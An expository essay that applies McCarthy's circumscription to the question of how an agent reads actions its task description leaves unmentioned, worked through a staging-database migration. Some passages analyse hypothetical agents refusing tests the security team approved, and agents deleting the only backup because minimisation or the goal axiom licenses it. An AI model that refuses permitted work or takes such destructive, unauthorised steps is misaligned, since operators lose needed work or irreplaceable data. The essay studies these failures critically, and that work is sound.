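# Circumscription as a rule for reading what an agent's task description leaves unsaid

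## The problem of unmentioned actions and the idea of circumscription

Circumscription is a method in logic for drawing conclusions from what a set of statements leaves out. It comes from *Circumscription* (1980), in which John McCarthy, a computer scientist at Stanford University, tried to give computer programs a form of common sense. Loosely put, the reasoner assumes that a thing lacks a certain property unless the statements imply otherwise. For example, someone who knows that three objects are blocks, and has no reason to think there are others, concludes that those three are the only blocks.

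Instructions to AI agents have gaps of the same kind. An agent here is a program that carries out a task by choosing actions such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. Whoever writes the task description permits some actions, forbids a few, and says nothing about the rest. When an agent considers an unmentioned action, it must treat the action as permitted, treat it as forbidden, or leave the question open. Circumscription might settle which, since it is an exact rule whose behaviour logicians have studied for more than forty years. It is less clear whether the rule gives a reason to prefer one answer or only works out the consequences of an answer the designer already preferred.

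### Two silences in a river-crossing puzzle

McCarthy started from what he called the qualification problem. Since 1960 he had been proposing a program that would store its knowledge as sentences of logic and choose its actions by deduction. To deduce that rowing will get it across a river, such a program must have a sentence giving the conditions under which rowing works. The boat must have oars and rowlocks (the brackets that hold the oars), and these must be unbroken and fit each other. McCarthy observed that adding more requirements makes the rule almost impossible to apply, yet someone can still think of others.

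McCarthy illustrates the problem with an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a rowboat that seats two. If the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on either bank, the cannibals will eat the missionaries. Saul Amarel, another computer scientist, had represented each state of the puzzle with three numbers, for the missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The puzzle begins at 331 and ends at 000, and a solution takes eleven crossings. McCarthy wanted to know what justifies the step from the English wording to those three numbers. Some of the justification is ordinary knowledge that the puzzle never states, such as that rowing across a river does not change how many missionaries there are. Even if all of that knowledge were written down as extra premises, a gap would remain.

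To show the gap, McCarthy imagined an exasperating solver who proposes to walk half a mile upstream and cross by a bridge. When the person posing the puzzle objects that it mentions no bridge, the solver answers that "they don't say there isn't a bridge". He is right, and he would still be right if the puzzle were translated into logic. If bridges are ruled out, he suggests a helicopter, then a winged horse, or having the others hang on to the outside of the boat while two row. When the poser gives up and tells him the standard solution, he objects that the boat might have a leak or no oars, or that a sea monster might swim up the river and swallow it.

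The solver exploits two omissions in the puzzle. It does not rule out other means of crossing, so he adds a bridge, which makes more possible than the puzzler intended. It also does not rule out obstacles, so he refuses to rely on the boat, which makes less possible than intended. Longer wording does not fix either problem. McCarthy thought it would be cheating to add that the boat is the only way across and that nothing can go wrong with it, because people solve the puzzle without any such clause. He also suspected that the only wording without loopholes would amount to spelling out Amarel's three numbers in English.

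Circumscription handles both omissions with one assumption, that certain kinds of things exist only if the statements and common knowledge require them to. Means of crossing are one such kind. Nothing requires a bridge, so the reasoner concludes that there is none. McCarthy raises the objection that, by the same reasoning, there are no oars either. He answers it by applying the assumption to obstacles as well. It is common knowledge that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it. Nothing in the facts requires an obstacle, so the reasoner concludes that none exists and that the boat is usable, without having to establish that there are oars.

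This requires the language to treat the things that can be wrong with a boat as entities. Philosophers may dislike that, but McCarthy replied that ordinary speech already does it. He challenged anyone who wanted to avoid such entities to express "Besides leakiness, there is something else wrong with the boat" in their own formalism.

McCarthy gave two reasons for not relying on probability instead, which might seem a simpler way to rule out an unlikely bridge. First, he argued that nobody can sensibly assign a probability to a situation as contrived as this puzzle, so a conditional probability of a bridge means little. Second, people settle on the normal reading before they have thought of bridges or sea monsters, so at that stage they have no list of possibilities to assign probabilities to. The first reason depends on the puzzle being artificial, and a company with records of a thousand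 similar jobs might well estimate how often some action does harm. The second applies better to task descriptions, because their writers have usually not thought of most of the actions they leave out.

### Models, minimal models and conclusions that can disappear

Stating the assumption exactly requires a few terms. A model of a set of statements is a complete way things could be in which all of them are true. In a given model, the extension of a predicate, such as "is a block", is the set of things the predicate is true of.

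McCarthy's simplest example has three statements: A is a block, B is a block, and C is a block. Suppose there is also a fourth object, D. The statements are true in a model where only A, B and C are blocks, and also in one where all four objects are. In ordinary logic a conclusion follows only if it holds in every model, so the statements don't determine whether D is a block. Circumscription considers only minimal models, those for which no comparable model gives the predicate a strictly smaller extension. Here, comparable models contain the same objects and differ only in which of them are blocks. This rules out the second model, since the first has a smaller set of blocks. The first is minimal because removing A, B or C from that set would make one of the statements false. Circumscription accepts whatever is true in every minimal model, so it follows that A, B and C are the only blocks.

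McCarthy noted, citing work by the logician Martin Davis, that minimal models do not always exist. This can happen only when there are infinitely many things to consider, because otherwise a model can be shrunk only so many times. An agent with a short, fixed list of actions does not have this problem.

If someone adds the statement that D is a block, the conclusion about A, B and C no longer follows, although none of the earlier statements is false. This cannot happen in ordinary logic, which is called monotonic because a proof remains valid when premises are added. Inference is non-monotonic if an added statement can remove a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) presents non-monotonic logics as models of defeasible reasoning, in which people draw conclusions that they may later withdraw. In the river puzzle, adding that there is a bridge a mile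 upstream and that the boat leaks contradicts nothing already stated, but it removes both of the conclusions that circumscription had supplied.

A simpler convention, the closed-world assumption, treats as false anything that a set of statements does not imply. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, gave the example of an airline's records, where a user who finds no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse concludes that the flight does not connect them. For the three blocks, this convention gives the same result as circumscription. It fails on "A or B is a block". That statement implies neither that A is a block nor that B is, so the convention treats both claims as false, which contradicts the statement. Under circumscription, the statement has two minimal models, one in which only A is a block and one in which only B is. It follows that exactly one of them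 is a block, but not which one. This conclusion still goes slightly beyond the original statement, which allows both to be blocks.

Reiter proved that the contradiction cannot arise in a consistent database whose clauses each contain at most one positive claim, such as a plain list of permitted actions. He also acknowledged that leaving negative facts unwritten presumes total knowledge of the domain. An airline has that knowledge about its own flights, but the writer of a task description seldom has it about everything an agent could do.

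McCarthy later generalized the "something" that prevents the use of a boat. *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* (McCarthy, 1985), a draft of a paper published the following year, introduced a single predicate, *ab*, for "abnormal". One writes a default so that it applies to whatever is not abnormal, as in "a bird that is not abnormal flies", and then minimizes abnormality. If a reasoner knows only that Tweety is a bird, nothing requires Tweety to be abnormal. The reasoner may then conclude that Tweety flies, provided that the set of flying things can change along with the set of abnormal ones. Since everything is abnormal in some way, McCarthy attached abnormality to particular aspects of a thing. A penguin is abnormal with respect to flying but can still be a normal bird with respect to feathers.

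Minimizing abnormality works well for unmentioned obstacles. A leaking boat, for example, is abnormal in a respect that matters for crossing rivers. McCarthy was more doubtful that it works for unmentioned objects. He wrote that it did not seem to cover many of his 1980 examples, in which the aim is to limit a set to the objects that must belong to it. The unmentioned bridge looks like such a case. An abnormality default also requires someone to specify what is normal, and for an action that a task description leaves out, "normally allowed" is as easy to write as "normally not allowed".

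### Inference in puzzles, conjecture in life

McCarthy concluded that circumscription works as a rule of inference for someone solving a puzzle, but only as a rule of conjecture for someone dealing with real events. By convention, a puzzle contains nothing beyond what its text mentions or what follows from the text and common knowledge. A solver who circumscribes the text is applying that convention, so the absence of a bridge is as certain as anything else in the puzzle. If six travellers explained the same difficulty to someone sitting on a real river bank, that person would treat the absence of a bridge as a hypothesis and might sensibly go and look.

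The reasoner conjectures that the facts at hand include all the relevant ones. If they do not, the result can be wrong even though every step was correct. McCarthy left open what a program should do with such a conjecture. He wrote that it might carry out its plan immediately, or be more cautious and look for further facts that could change the plan.

A task description is like a puzzle in that one party writes it for another and expects the reader to fill in what is obvious. It is also like the river bank, because the databases and backups exist whether or not the writer mentions them, and the agent has no settled convention to rely on that everything important has been listed. The McCarthy draft of 1985 adds a use of non-monotonic reasoning that is closer to this case, as a convention of communication between two people, and gives an order for a birdcage as the example. Comparing logical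 models cannot establish whether the people who write task descriptions and the agents that read them share any such convention, because that is a fact about those people and agents.

### A staging database and five actions

For example, an agent might be asked to migrate a table in a staging database, which means moving the table's data into a new structure. Staging is a copy of a live system where engineers try out changes before they reach customers. Of the agent's five actions, the task description permits `read_staging` and `write_staging`, forbids `email_customers`, and does not mention `run_tests` or `delete_backup`.

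| Action | In the task description | Default-deny reading | Default-permit reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_staging` | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| `write_staging` | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| `run_tests` | unmentioned | not permitted | permitted |
| `delete_backup` | unmentioned | not permitted | permitted |
| `email_customers` | forbidden | not permitted | not permitted |

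Ordinary logic leaves the two unmentioned actions undecided, because the description is consistent with four combinations: the agent may do both, neither, only the first or only the second. A default-deny reading treats unmentioned actions as not permitted, which leaves only the combination in which the agent may do neither. A default-permit reading treats them as permitted, which leaves only the one in which it may do both.

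Default-deny forbids the agent to run the tests, which most engineers would expect it to do after changing a table. Default-permit allows it to delete the backup, which may be the only way to undo a bad migration. Each reading treats the two actions alike because it ignores what they do. The agent could also leave one or both actions undecided, but it would then have to get an answer from somewhere other than the description, for instance by asking.

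Under default-deny, the table has the same entry for `run_tests` and `email_customers`, but new instructions affect the two refusals differently. The refusal to run the tests is a non-monotonic conclusion, so it disappears if the operator, the person who set the task, adds a line permitting them, and nothing in the description conflicts. The ban on emailing customers is a premise, so adding a line that permits those emails while leaving the ban in place makes the description contradict itself.

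The river puzzle has a precedent for both readings. Permission can be treated like the bridge, as absent unless the text supplies it, in which case the agent should leave the backup alone. If prohibition is instead treated as absent by default, like the leak, the agent may delete the backup. The first reading assumes as few permissions as possible, and the second as few prohibitions. The comparison with the bridge is imperfect, because the puzzle-solver doesn't know whether a bridge exists and could find out by walking upstream. The agent knows that `delete_backup` exists and works, but it doesn't know whether the operator would allow it, and it can't find that out just by checking that the command runs.

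## Choosing what to minimize, what to fix and what to let vary

The river puzzle gives a precedent for both readings because "minimize" is an incomplete instruction. Someone has to choose which predicates to make as small as possible and what else may change to achieve that. In the staging example, these choices determine whether the agent refuses to run the tests, runs them, or gets no answer. Each choice has its own place in the formula that defines circumscription.

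### The formula and the order on models

Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński (2007), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, write the definition in the notation of Vladimir Lifschitz, a logician who worked out many of the method's formal properties. Let A be one sentence that joins all the statements together. P stands for the predicates to minimize, and Z for the predicates that may vary. The circumscription of P in A, with Z varied, is this sentence:

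CIRC[A; P; Z] = A(P, Z) ∧ ¬∃p ∃z [A(p, z) ∧ p < P]

Here ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and ∃ means "there exists". The part before the first ∧ is the original set of statements. Circumscription keeps all of them, so it can add conclusions but never removes one that follows from them in ordinary logic.

The rest of the formula means that no predicates p and z meet both conditions in the square brackets. The first condition, A(p, z), means that the statements would still be true if p and z replaced P and Z. The second, p < P, means that P is true of everything p is true of, and of something else. If some p and z meet both conditions, P is larger than the statements require, and the formula is false. This is a sentence of second-order logic because the lower-case letters range over predicates, not individual objects.

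Any predicate of A that is in neither list is fixed. The formula has no replacement for it, so a rival must make the statements true without changing it. McCarthy compared this to a minimization problem in calculus, where one quantity is minimized, some others are variables that may take whatever values achieve the minimum, and the rest are parameters on which the minimum depends.

The same idea can be expressed as an order on models. A model M1 is at least as preferred as a model M2 if both contain the same objects, both agree on everything fixed, and each minimized predicate's extension in M1 lies within its extension in M2. M1 is strictly preferred if M2 is not also at least as preferred as M1. These conditions do not involve the varied predicates, so two models can be comparable however they differ on them. Brewka and colleagues state that the models of the formula are exactly the minimal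 models under this order. We can therefore use either the formula or a list of models, and the list is easier for five actions.

Whether a predicate is fixed or allowed to vary can change which conclusions follow. TU Dresden's *Introduction to Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (2017), a set of lecture slides, shows this with Tweety, a bird that should fly unless it is abnormal. Suppose that abnormality is minimized and everything else is fixed. Consider a model whose only object, Tweety, is an abnormal bird that does not fly. Normal birds fly, so making Tweety normal would require making it fly. But the set of flying things is fixed, so this model is not comparable with the one in which Tweety is normal and flies. The flightless model is therefore minimal, and it does not follow that Tweety flies. If the set of flying things may vary, the two models become comparable and the flightless one is no longer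 minimal.

The slides generalize this example in a theorem about theories that make no existence claims, such as "there is a bird that swims". In these theories, minimizing some predicates while fixing the others never yields a new fact about whether a fixed predicate is true of a named object. A default about permission would therefore accomplish nothing if permission itself were fixed.

Letting a predicate vary does not minimize it, however. In *Compiling Circumscriptive Theories into Logic Programs*, Gelfond and Lifschitz (1988) give an example in which Tweety and Opus are birds, Opus is abnormal, and the axioms contain nothing about Joe except that the three are different individuals. Minimizing "abnormal" and "bird" while letting "flies" vary implies that Tweety flies and that Joe is not a bird. It remains open whether Opus flies and whether Joe does, because neither answer in either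 case would add an abnormal thing or a bird. A varied predicate takes a definite value only where that value helps to make a minimized predicate smaller.

### Where the policy comes from

A circumscription policy, as Gelfond and Lifschitz use the term, is the choice of which predicates to minimize and which to vary, together with any ranking among the minimized ones. The same axioms can have different consequences under different policies. In the example with Joe, they note that fixing "bird" would be just as reasonable. Whether Joe is a bird would then be open, but it would follow that he flies if he is one.

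McCarthy considered it too narrow to minimize everything, as logic programming does, even though applying that policy to every theory would avoid having to choose for each one. He complained that some of the literature had equated non-monotonic reasoning with this policy. He thought the mistake had led to theorems about the limits of such reasoning that were irrelevant to AI and databases.

McCarthy tried another uniform policy, in which a reasoner always minimizes abnormality and lets every predicate vary. The axioms would then have to be strong enough to rule out unwanted changes in the other predicates. He had hoped that this would suffice for common sense knowledge, but he found a counterexample. Suppose that things in general don't fly, canaries normally do, and Tweety is a canary. Tweety must be an exception to one of these defaults. Common sense makes him an exception to the first,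 so he flies, but the uniform policy gives no reason to prefer that conclusion.

McCarthy also considered how a program would determine which policy to use. A programmer could build the policy into the program, but McCarthy wanted a program's knowledge to be in sentences that other programs could reuse. The policy could not simply be another axiom, because it is an instruction for constructing the circumscription formula, which contains all of the axioms and must be reconstructed whenever someone adds one. McCarthy proposed keeping a separate policy database, a solution he called "admittedly somewhat unsatisfactory". An entry might list "abnormal" as the predicate to minimize and "abnormal", "flies", "bird", "ostrich" and "penguin" as the predicates that may vary. He noted that such lists are awkward to maintain, since anyone who adds a new kind of bird must also change the entry.

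Lifschitz (1987), in *Circumscriptive Theories*, later proposed stating the policy inside the theory. He observed that every application of circumscription needs a policy, and that people usually described it informally or in a notation outside the theory. In his formalism the policy is a set of axioms in the knowledge base, alongside the axioms about birds or blocks, so one can also reason about the policy within the theory.

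Lifschitz's proposal would improve task descriptions, because an operator could read the policy in the same file as the permissions, and a reviewer could object to it. A policy in the agent's code is harder to find and may surprise an operator who assumed the opposite. The proposal changes where the policy is written down, but a person must still decide what it should be.

Computer security has long treated this as a decision. In *The Complexity of Circumscription in Description Logic*, Bonatti, Lutz and Wolter (2014) discuss access-control rules for requests that nobody has explicitly allowed or denied. An open policy grants such requests and a closed policy denies them, corresponding to the default-permit and default-deny readings. Their formalism can be used for such rules. It applies circumscription to description logics, a family of logics for classifying things. They hold that the right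 combination of fixed and varied predicates depends on the application, and leave the choice to the user.

### Permissions and prohibitions in the staging example

Before a policy can be applied to the staging task, the task description has to be put into logic. Two predicates are enough, Permitted and Forbidden. `read_staging` and `write_staging` are permitted, and `email_customers` is forbidden. The objects are the five actions, all distinct. The description does not settle how the two predicates are related, and their relation matters as much as the policy.

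Suppose first that no action can be both permitted and forbidden, but an action can be neither. The two unmentioned actions, `run_tests` and `delete_backup`, then have three possible statuses each, which makes nine models.

Minimizing both predicates leaves one of the nine models. In it, Permitted contains only the two staging actions, and Forbidden contains only `email_customers`. Minimization rules out any model that also permits or forbids an unmentioned action, because that model enlarges at least one predicate without shrinking either. Running the tests and deleting the backup are therefore neither permitted nor forbidden.

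This conclusion is definite, but the agent still needs a rule for actions in the gap. If it may do only what is permitted, it must leave both actions alone. If it may do whatever is not forbidden, it may do both. Legal theorists call this weak permission, as opposed to the strong permission that a rule expressly grants. Circumscription does not supply either of these default rules.

A designer can close the gap by adding that every action is either permitted or forbidden. Four of the nine models satisfy this addition, one for each way of sorting the two unmentioned actions. Suppose the policy is to minimize Permitted and let Forbidden vary. Take a model in which the tests are permitted and the deletion is forbidden. Moving `run_tests` from Permitted to Forbidden keeps all the statements true and makes the set of permitted actions smaller, so the formula excludes the original model. The same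 argument excludes every other model that permits an unmentioned action, leaving only the model in which both are forbidden.

If the designer instead minimizes Forbidden and lets Permitted vary, the reverse argument shows that both actions are permitted, even though the description and the definition of circumscription are the same.

All four models remain minimal under two other policies. If the designer minimizes both predicates together, moving `run_tests` out of Permitted makes Forbidden larger, so neither model is preferred to the other. If the designer minimizes Permitted but fixes Forbidden, `run_tests` cannot leave Permitted, because it would have to enter Forbidden. In both cases the agent knows that each action is either permitted or forbidden, but it cannot use circumscription to determine which.

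| Relation between the predicates | Policy | Models left | `run_tests` and `delete_backup` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint only | no circumscription | 9 | undecided |
| Disjoint only | minimize both | 1 | neither permitted nor forbidden |
| Disjoint only | minimize Permitted, vary Forbidden | 4 | not permitted; undecided whether forbidden |
| Disjoint only | minimize Forbidden, vary Permitted | 4 | not forbidden; undecided whether permitted |
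| Exactly one holds | no circumscription | 4 | undecided |
| Exactly one holds | minimize Permitted, vary Forbidden | 1 | both forbidden |
| Exactly one holds | minimize Forbidden, vary Permitted | 1 | both permitted |
| Exactly one holds | minimize both | 4 | undecided |
| Exactly one holds | minimize Permitted, fix Forbidden | 4 | undecided |

The two rows in which one predicate is minimized and the predicates are only required to be disjoint resemble the case of Joe. Minimizing Permitted removes the unmentioned actions from it but leaves open whether they are forbidden, because that makes no difference to the size of Permitted.

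No row distinguishes the two actions, and no policy for these two predicates could. The description contains only one fact about `run_tests`, that it is one of the five, and it contains the same fact about `delete_backup`. Swapping the two names would leave the description unchanged, so whatever follows about one follows about the other. An engineer who wants the agent to run the tests and keep the backup has to add something that distinguishes them, such as a fact about what each action does.

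### The same defaults written with abnormality

The choice may look less arbitrary when it is written in McCarthy's later style, with an abnormality predicate. People have opinions about what is normal, and "minimize abnormality" sounds like a neutral policy. For this version let "forbidden" simply mean "not permitted", so that one predicate is enough. The default-deny reading then rests on this axiom:

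∀x (¬ab(x) → ¬Permitted(x))

For every action x, if x is not abnormal, then x is not permitted. The default-permit reading uses an axiom that differs by one negation sign:

∀x (¬ab(x) → Permitted(x))

Under both the default-deny and default-permit axioms, the policy is to minimize *ab* and let Permitted vary. With the default-deny axiom, the two staging actions have to be abnormal because the description permits them. Nothing requires any other action to be abnormal, so the agent may neither run the tests nor delete the backup. With the default-permit axiom, only `email_customers` has to be abnormal, so the agent may run the tests and delete the backup.

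Under default-deny, reading the staging database counts as abnormal, although it is the most routine action on the list. "Abnormal" here means only that something is exempt from the default. McCarthy's axioms use the word the same way. He started from the default that things do not fly, so every bird is abnormal in that respect, including the ones that fly as birds normally do.

In this example the abnormality predicate adds nothing independent. The default-deny axiom is equivalent to "everything permitted is abnormal". Brewka and colleagues list the standard result that, if all one knows about a predicate is that it covers everything in some other set, minimizing it makes the two coincide. The abnormal actions are then exactly the permitted ones, so minimizing abnormality amounts to minimizing permissions. Under the default-permit axiom the abnormal actions are exactly the forbidden ones,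 so minimizing abnormality amounts to minimizing prohibitions. Abnormality predicates are more useful when a thing can be exceptional in several respects, but they give no basis for choosing between these two axioms.

The direction of the default is therefore an input to circumscription. If someone writes a default-deny axiom, the result is refusals, and minimization determines which actions are refused.

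Facts about what is normal could support one direction of minimization over another. Most commands that engineers run on a staging system may well be harmless, for example, and a designer could count them. The counts would be evidence for choosing an axiom, and the designer would have to weigh them before minimizing anything. A default can also be a policy that doesn't rest on frequencies. McCarthy includes representing a policy in his list of uses for non-monotonic reasoning, with an example he credits to Doyle in which a meeting will be on Wednesday unless someone explicitly decides otherwise. This default doesn't assume that most meetings happen on Wednesdays. "Refuse unless someone has given permission" can be a policy of the same sort, justified by the reasons for adopting it.

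### Why minimizing both sides decides nothing

A designer who doesn't want to favor either permissions or prohibitions might minimize both. When every action is either permitted or prohibited, this rules out none of the four models, because minimizing a predicate together with its negation has the same effect as fixing the predicate.

Suppose that a policy minimizes both Permitted and not-Permitted, and that one model is at least as preferred as a second. Because Permitted is minimized, every action permitted in the first model must also be permitted in the second. Because not-Permitted is minimized, every action not permitted in the first must also be not permitted in the second. The two models therefore permit exactly the same actions, so models that disagree about permission are not comparable. Fixing Permitted has the same effect.

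In *Eliminating the Fixed Predicates from a Circumscription* (1989), de Kleer and Konolige used this equivalence to remove fixed predicates. For each one, they added a new predicate defined as its negation and minimized the two together. Bonatti and colleagues use the same step in their description logics for classes of things, such as "whale". It does not work for relations between things, such as "has access to", because those logics cannot define a relation's negation.

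*Computing with Logic as Operator Elimination* (2011) describes ToyElim, a system for propositional logic whose notation uses the fact that fixing a predicate is equivalent to minimizing both it and its negation. A user marks a predicate with a plus sign to minimize it and with a minus sign to maximize it, which is the same as minimizing its negation. A predicate with both marks is therefore fixed, and one with no mark varies.

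In the staging example with four models, Forbidden is the negation of Permitted, so minimizing both predicates fixes them both and leaves nothing to vary. Bonatti and colleagues point out that a sentence containing only fixed predicates follows from a circumscribed theory exactly when it follows from the uncircumscribed theory in ordinary logic. Circumscription therefore adds no conclusions about what is permitted beyond those that already follow from the description.

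The result was different with nine models because an action could also be neither permitted nor forbidden, so Permitted and Forbidden could both shrink at once. An even-handed policy therefore leaves a gap, unless the designer has added that every action must be one or the other, in which case it leaves the question undecided. That addition changes what the agent can conclude, even though it looks like a minor clarification of terms.

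The same thing happens if the designer writes both abnormality defaults, one for denying and one for permitting, each with its own abnormality predicate. Every permitted action is then an exception to the default-deny axiom, and every other action is an exception to the default-permit axiom, so minimizing the two kinds of exception together has the same effect as holding permission fixed. Ranking one kind of exception as worse than the other would decide between the defaults, but the designer would also have to choose the ranking.

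Indecision is not necessarily a defect. If the description leaves a question open, "undecided" is more accurate than a definite answer, and the agent can ask the operator. But an agent that takes any action not ruled out would treat "undecided" as permission, and one that takes only actions proven to be permitted would treat it as refusal. As with the gap, the program that uses the conclusions would then set the default.

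### Facts that disappear when too much varies

Fixing too much prevents a default from having any effect, but McCarthy also warned against letting too much vary. In his bird example, he let only "abnormal" and "flies" vary. His axioms make every bird abnormal in one respect, since birds are exceptions to the default that things do not fly, so fewer birds means fewer abnormalities. He explained that if "bird" varied too, the axioms would imply that the only birds are ostriches, penguins and canaries, the kinds they name. If those three predicates could also vary, the minimization would remove every abnormality, and there would be no birds.

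This result follows logically, because the instruction was to avoid abnormality by any change the policy allows, and having no birds avoids it best. If we add the axioms that Tweety is a canary and Joe is an ostrich, we again get the expected answers that Tweety flies and Joe does not, even with all the species predicates varied.

Bonatti and colleagues get the same result with whales. Their axioms are that mammals live on land unless they are abnormal, and that whales are mammals that don't live on land. If "mammal" and "whale" are fixed and the facts about habitat vary, whales are the only abnormal mammals, and all other mammals live on land. If "whale" varies too, there are no whales. If we then add that Moby Dick is a whale, he is the only one. Bonatti and colleagues describe letting "whale" vary as the right policy for someone who thinks whales are so abnormal that one shouldn't believe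 in them without evidence.

A task description can lose facts in the same way. Suppose the designer of the staging agent uses the default-permit axiom and, to protect the backup, adds a safeguard that destructive actions are not permitted. The description does not list which actions are destructive, perhaps because the designer thought it obvious. A destructive action must be abnormal, since it is an exception to the default that actions are permitted.

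If Destructive varies along with Permitted, the minimization avoids these abnormalities by making as few actions destructive as the axioms allow. Only `email_customers` is abnormal, because the description forbids it outright. Since nothing written down says that `delete_backup` is destructive, it follows that it isn't and that the agent may run it. The safeguard is still a true axiom, but it applies to no unmentioned action.

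To avoid the conclusion that there are no ostriches, McCarthy considered adding an axiom that ostriches exist and letting the policy vary only the ostriches that are present. In the backup case, if the designer adds only an axiom that at least one action is destructive, the agent may still delete the backup, because the minimization can satisfy that axiom with `email_customers`, which is abnormal anyway.

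Fixing Destructive works better. The minimization may then change which actions are permitted but not which are destructive. It follows that the agent may perform an unmentioned action if and only if the action is not destructive. The permissions for `delete_backup` and `run_tests` therefore remain undecided until someone states whether each is destructive. Once the designer adds that `delete_backup` is destructive and `run_tests` is not, the agent may run the tests but may not delete the backup, which is the answer most engineers would want.

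The same mistake produces unnecessary refusals under default-deny. Suppose the agent may use any tool the security team has approved, and the approvals are in a separate register. If Approved varies while the agent minimizes permissions, the agent will conclude that the team has approved nothing beyond what the description mentions. It may then refuse to run tests that the team approved months ago.

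McCarthy's reason for fixing "bird" suggests how to choose which predicates to fix and which to let vary. He felt that in ordinary situations people settle what is a bird before they settle what flies. Similarly, we should settle whether a command destroys data, or whether a team has approved a tool, before deciding what the agent may do. Predicates for such facts should therefore stay fixed, and those for the agent's permissions should vary. If Destructive is fixed, an agent that has not been told what `delete_backup` does will know which fact it is missing, and it can inspect the command or ask the operator before going on.

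## Minimizing a formula: unmentioned steps that the goal requires

The axioms so far apply to each action separately, but an agent has to choose a whole plan, and a plan may need an action that the task description never mentions. To find the plan that departs least from the description, we have to minimize the condition that the agent does an action and the description does not name that action as permitted. McCarthy extended circumscription to such conditions in his second paper on the method and called the result formula circumscription.

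### From predicates to formulas

Let A(P) be the statements, where P stands for the predicates that may vary, and let E(P, x) be any formula about a thing x that uses those predicates. Circumscribing E in A gives this sentence:

A(P) ∧ ∀P′ [(A(P′) ∧ ∀x (E(P′, x) → E(P, x))) → ∀x (E(P′, x) ↔ E(P, x))]

This formula has the same structure as the one for minimizing predicates, except that it excludes a model if some alternative P′ makes the set of things satisfying E strictly smaller.

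The 1980 version singled out one predicate of the theory to minimize. In the new version, all the predicates in P have the same role, since each may take whatever extension helps make the set small.

McCarthy used the method to express the default that different names refer to different objects. To limit this default to names in a class C, he minimized the formula "if x and y are both in C, they name the same object". A pair with a name outside C always satisfies this formula, so minimizing it affects only pairs inside C.

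He also noted that formula circumscription reduces to the older kind. One way to show this is to name the formula with a new predicate U, by adding the definition ∀x (U(x) ↔ E(P, x)). One then minimizes U and lets P vary:

CIRC[A(P) ∧ ∀x (U(x) ↔ E(P, x)); U; P]

The definition fixes U once P is fixed, so a rival makes U smaller exactly when it makes the set of things satisfying E smaller. The known facts about minimal models therefore still apply. The designer can now minimize any condition the language can express, and has to pick one.

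### Two ways to free disk space

Suppose the migration copies the table before replacing it, and the staging disk is too full for the copy. The agent has a sixth action, `request_quota`, which requests more space from the storage service. The description doesn't mention this action. Only `request_quota` or `delete_backup` can provide enough space.

Let Does(x) mean that the agent's plan includes x, and Named(x) that the description names x as permitted. The axioms are:

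- Named is true of `read_staging` and `write_staging`, and of nothing else.
- The agent does not do `email_customers`.
- If the agent completes the migration, it does both staging actions and has enough disk space.
- If it has enough disk space, it does `delete_backup` or `request_quota`.
- The agent completes the migration.

The formula to minimize is Does(x) ∧ ¬Named(x). Everything except Named may vary. If Named could vary too, and the first axiom lacked the words "and of nothing else", minimizing the formula could make Named true of whatever the agent does, much as minimization earlier removed unmentioned actions from Destructive.

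Every plan that satisfies the axioms includes the two staging actions and leaves out the emails. It also includes the deletion, the quota request or both, with or without the tests, which makes six plans. Four of them contain an unnamed action they could drop. The other two are minimal:

- The agent deletes the backup and does nothing else that is unnamed.
- The agent requests quota and does nothing else that is unnamed.

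Neither set of unnamed actions contains the other, so the two plans are incomparable, like the two minimal models of "A or B is a block".

It follows that the agent takes exactly one of the two steps and does not run the tests. The second conclusion is odd because an engineer would want the tests. Minimization drops them because the goal doesn't require them, yet it keeps a plan that destroys the backup. The formula measures departure from the description and treats harmless and harmful departures alike.

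This still doesn't settle how the agent should free the space. If it takes only the steps found in every minimal model, it will take neither of the two steps that would free space, but if it is allowed to carry out any minimal plan, it might delete the backup.

### When deletion is the only way left

Now suppose the storage service is down, so the agent cannot request quota. The agent deletes the backup in both remaining plans, and in one of them it also runs the tests. The plan without the tests is minimal, so it follows that the agent deletes the backup.

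The deletion of the backup follows in ordinary logic, before any minimization, because the agent completes the migration, the migration needs space, and only deletion can free any. Circumscription keeps every such consequence, so the deletion would still follow if we minimized a different formula or changed what to fix and what to vary. Minimization only leaves out the tests here.

If reaching the goal is an axiom, minimizing unnamed actions still permits any that the goal requires. It rules out unnecessary steps, even harmless ones, but does not limit how harmful a necessary step can be.

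A designer can instead make permission the axiom and let the goal fail:

∀x (Does(x) → Named(x))

This replaces the axiom that the agent completes the migration. The agent may now only read and write staging data, which frees no space. It follows that the migration will not be completed. The agent can work this out before it changes anything, then stop and report what is missing. Treating the goal and the permission limit as defaults, with the limit ranked above the goal, has the same effect. Keeping both as axioms would make the statements contradictory, so there would be no models for circumscription to minimize over.

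### Permission for necessary means

The case for the goal axiom starts from the ordinary view that telling someone to do a thing permits them to take the steps it requires. American law has a version of this view. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2024), a teaching text, quotes the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's summary of the law on people who act for others. A person's authority to act for someone else, called the principal, includes acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". A driver told to take a package across the country may buy gasoline, and an auctioneer hired to sell goods may accept bids. Instructions usually leave such steps out, and an assistant who refused to take them would be of little use. Requesting disk space for a migration looks very much like the driver's purchase of gasoline.

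The legal rule has a qualification that the goal axiom lacks. It covers necessary acts "as the agent reasonably understands" the principal's words and objectives, and what is reasonable depends partly on context. An Open Casebook exercise concerns a woman whose relatives authorize her to settle a lawsuit with a man who cuts timber on the family's land. Does that authority, by itself, let her transfer the land to him? Even if he would accept nothing less, the relatives could fairly object that asking her to end a dispute about their property did not authorize her to give it away.

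Deleting the backup is closer to giving away the land. The operator presumably wants to be able to recover the data at least as much as they want to migrate the table, but the axioms include only the migration. An agent that knew both objectives would not conclude that the instruction covers the deletion just because the migration depends on it.

The case for the permission axiom is that wrongly going ahead can be harder to correct than stopping unnecessarily. If the agent stops when it could have gone ahead, the operator loses some time and can add a line to the description. If it wrongly deletes the only backup, the loss may be permanent.

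Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), adopted this axiom for household robots and similar agents. Their agent treats every feature of its surroundings as locked until it knows that the user doesn't mind a change. They argued that users lack the time, patience or foresight to list everything, and may wrongly assume the agent has common sense about cats and vases. They conceded that the agent might then have no permitted way to reach its goal.

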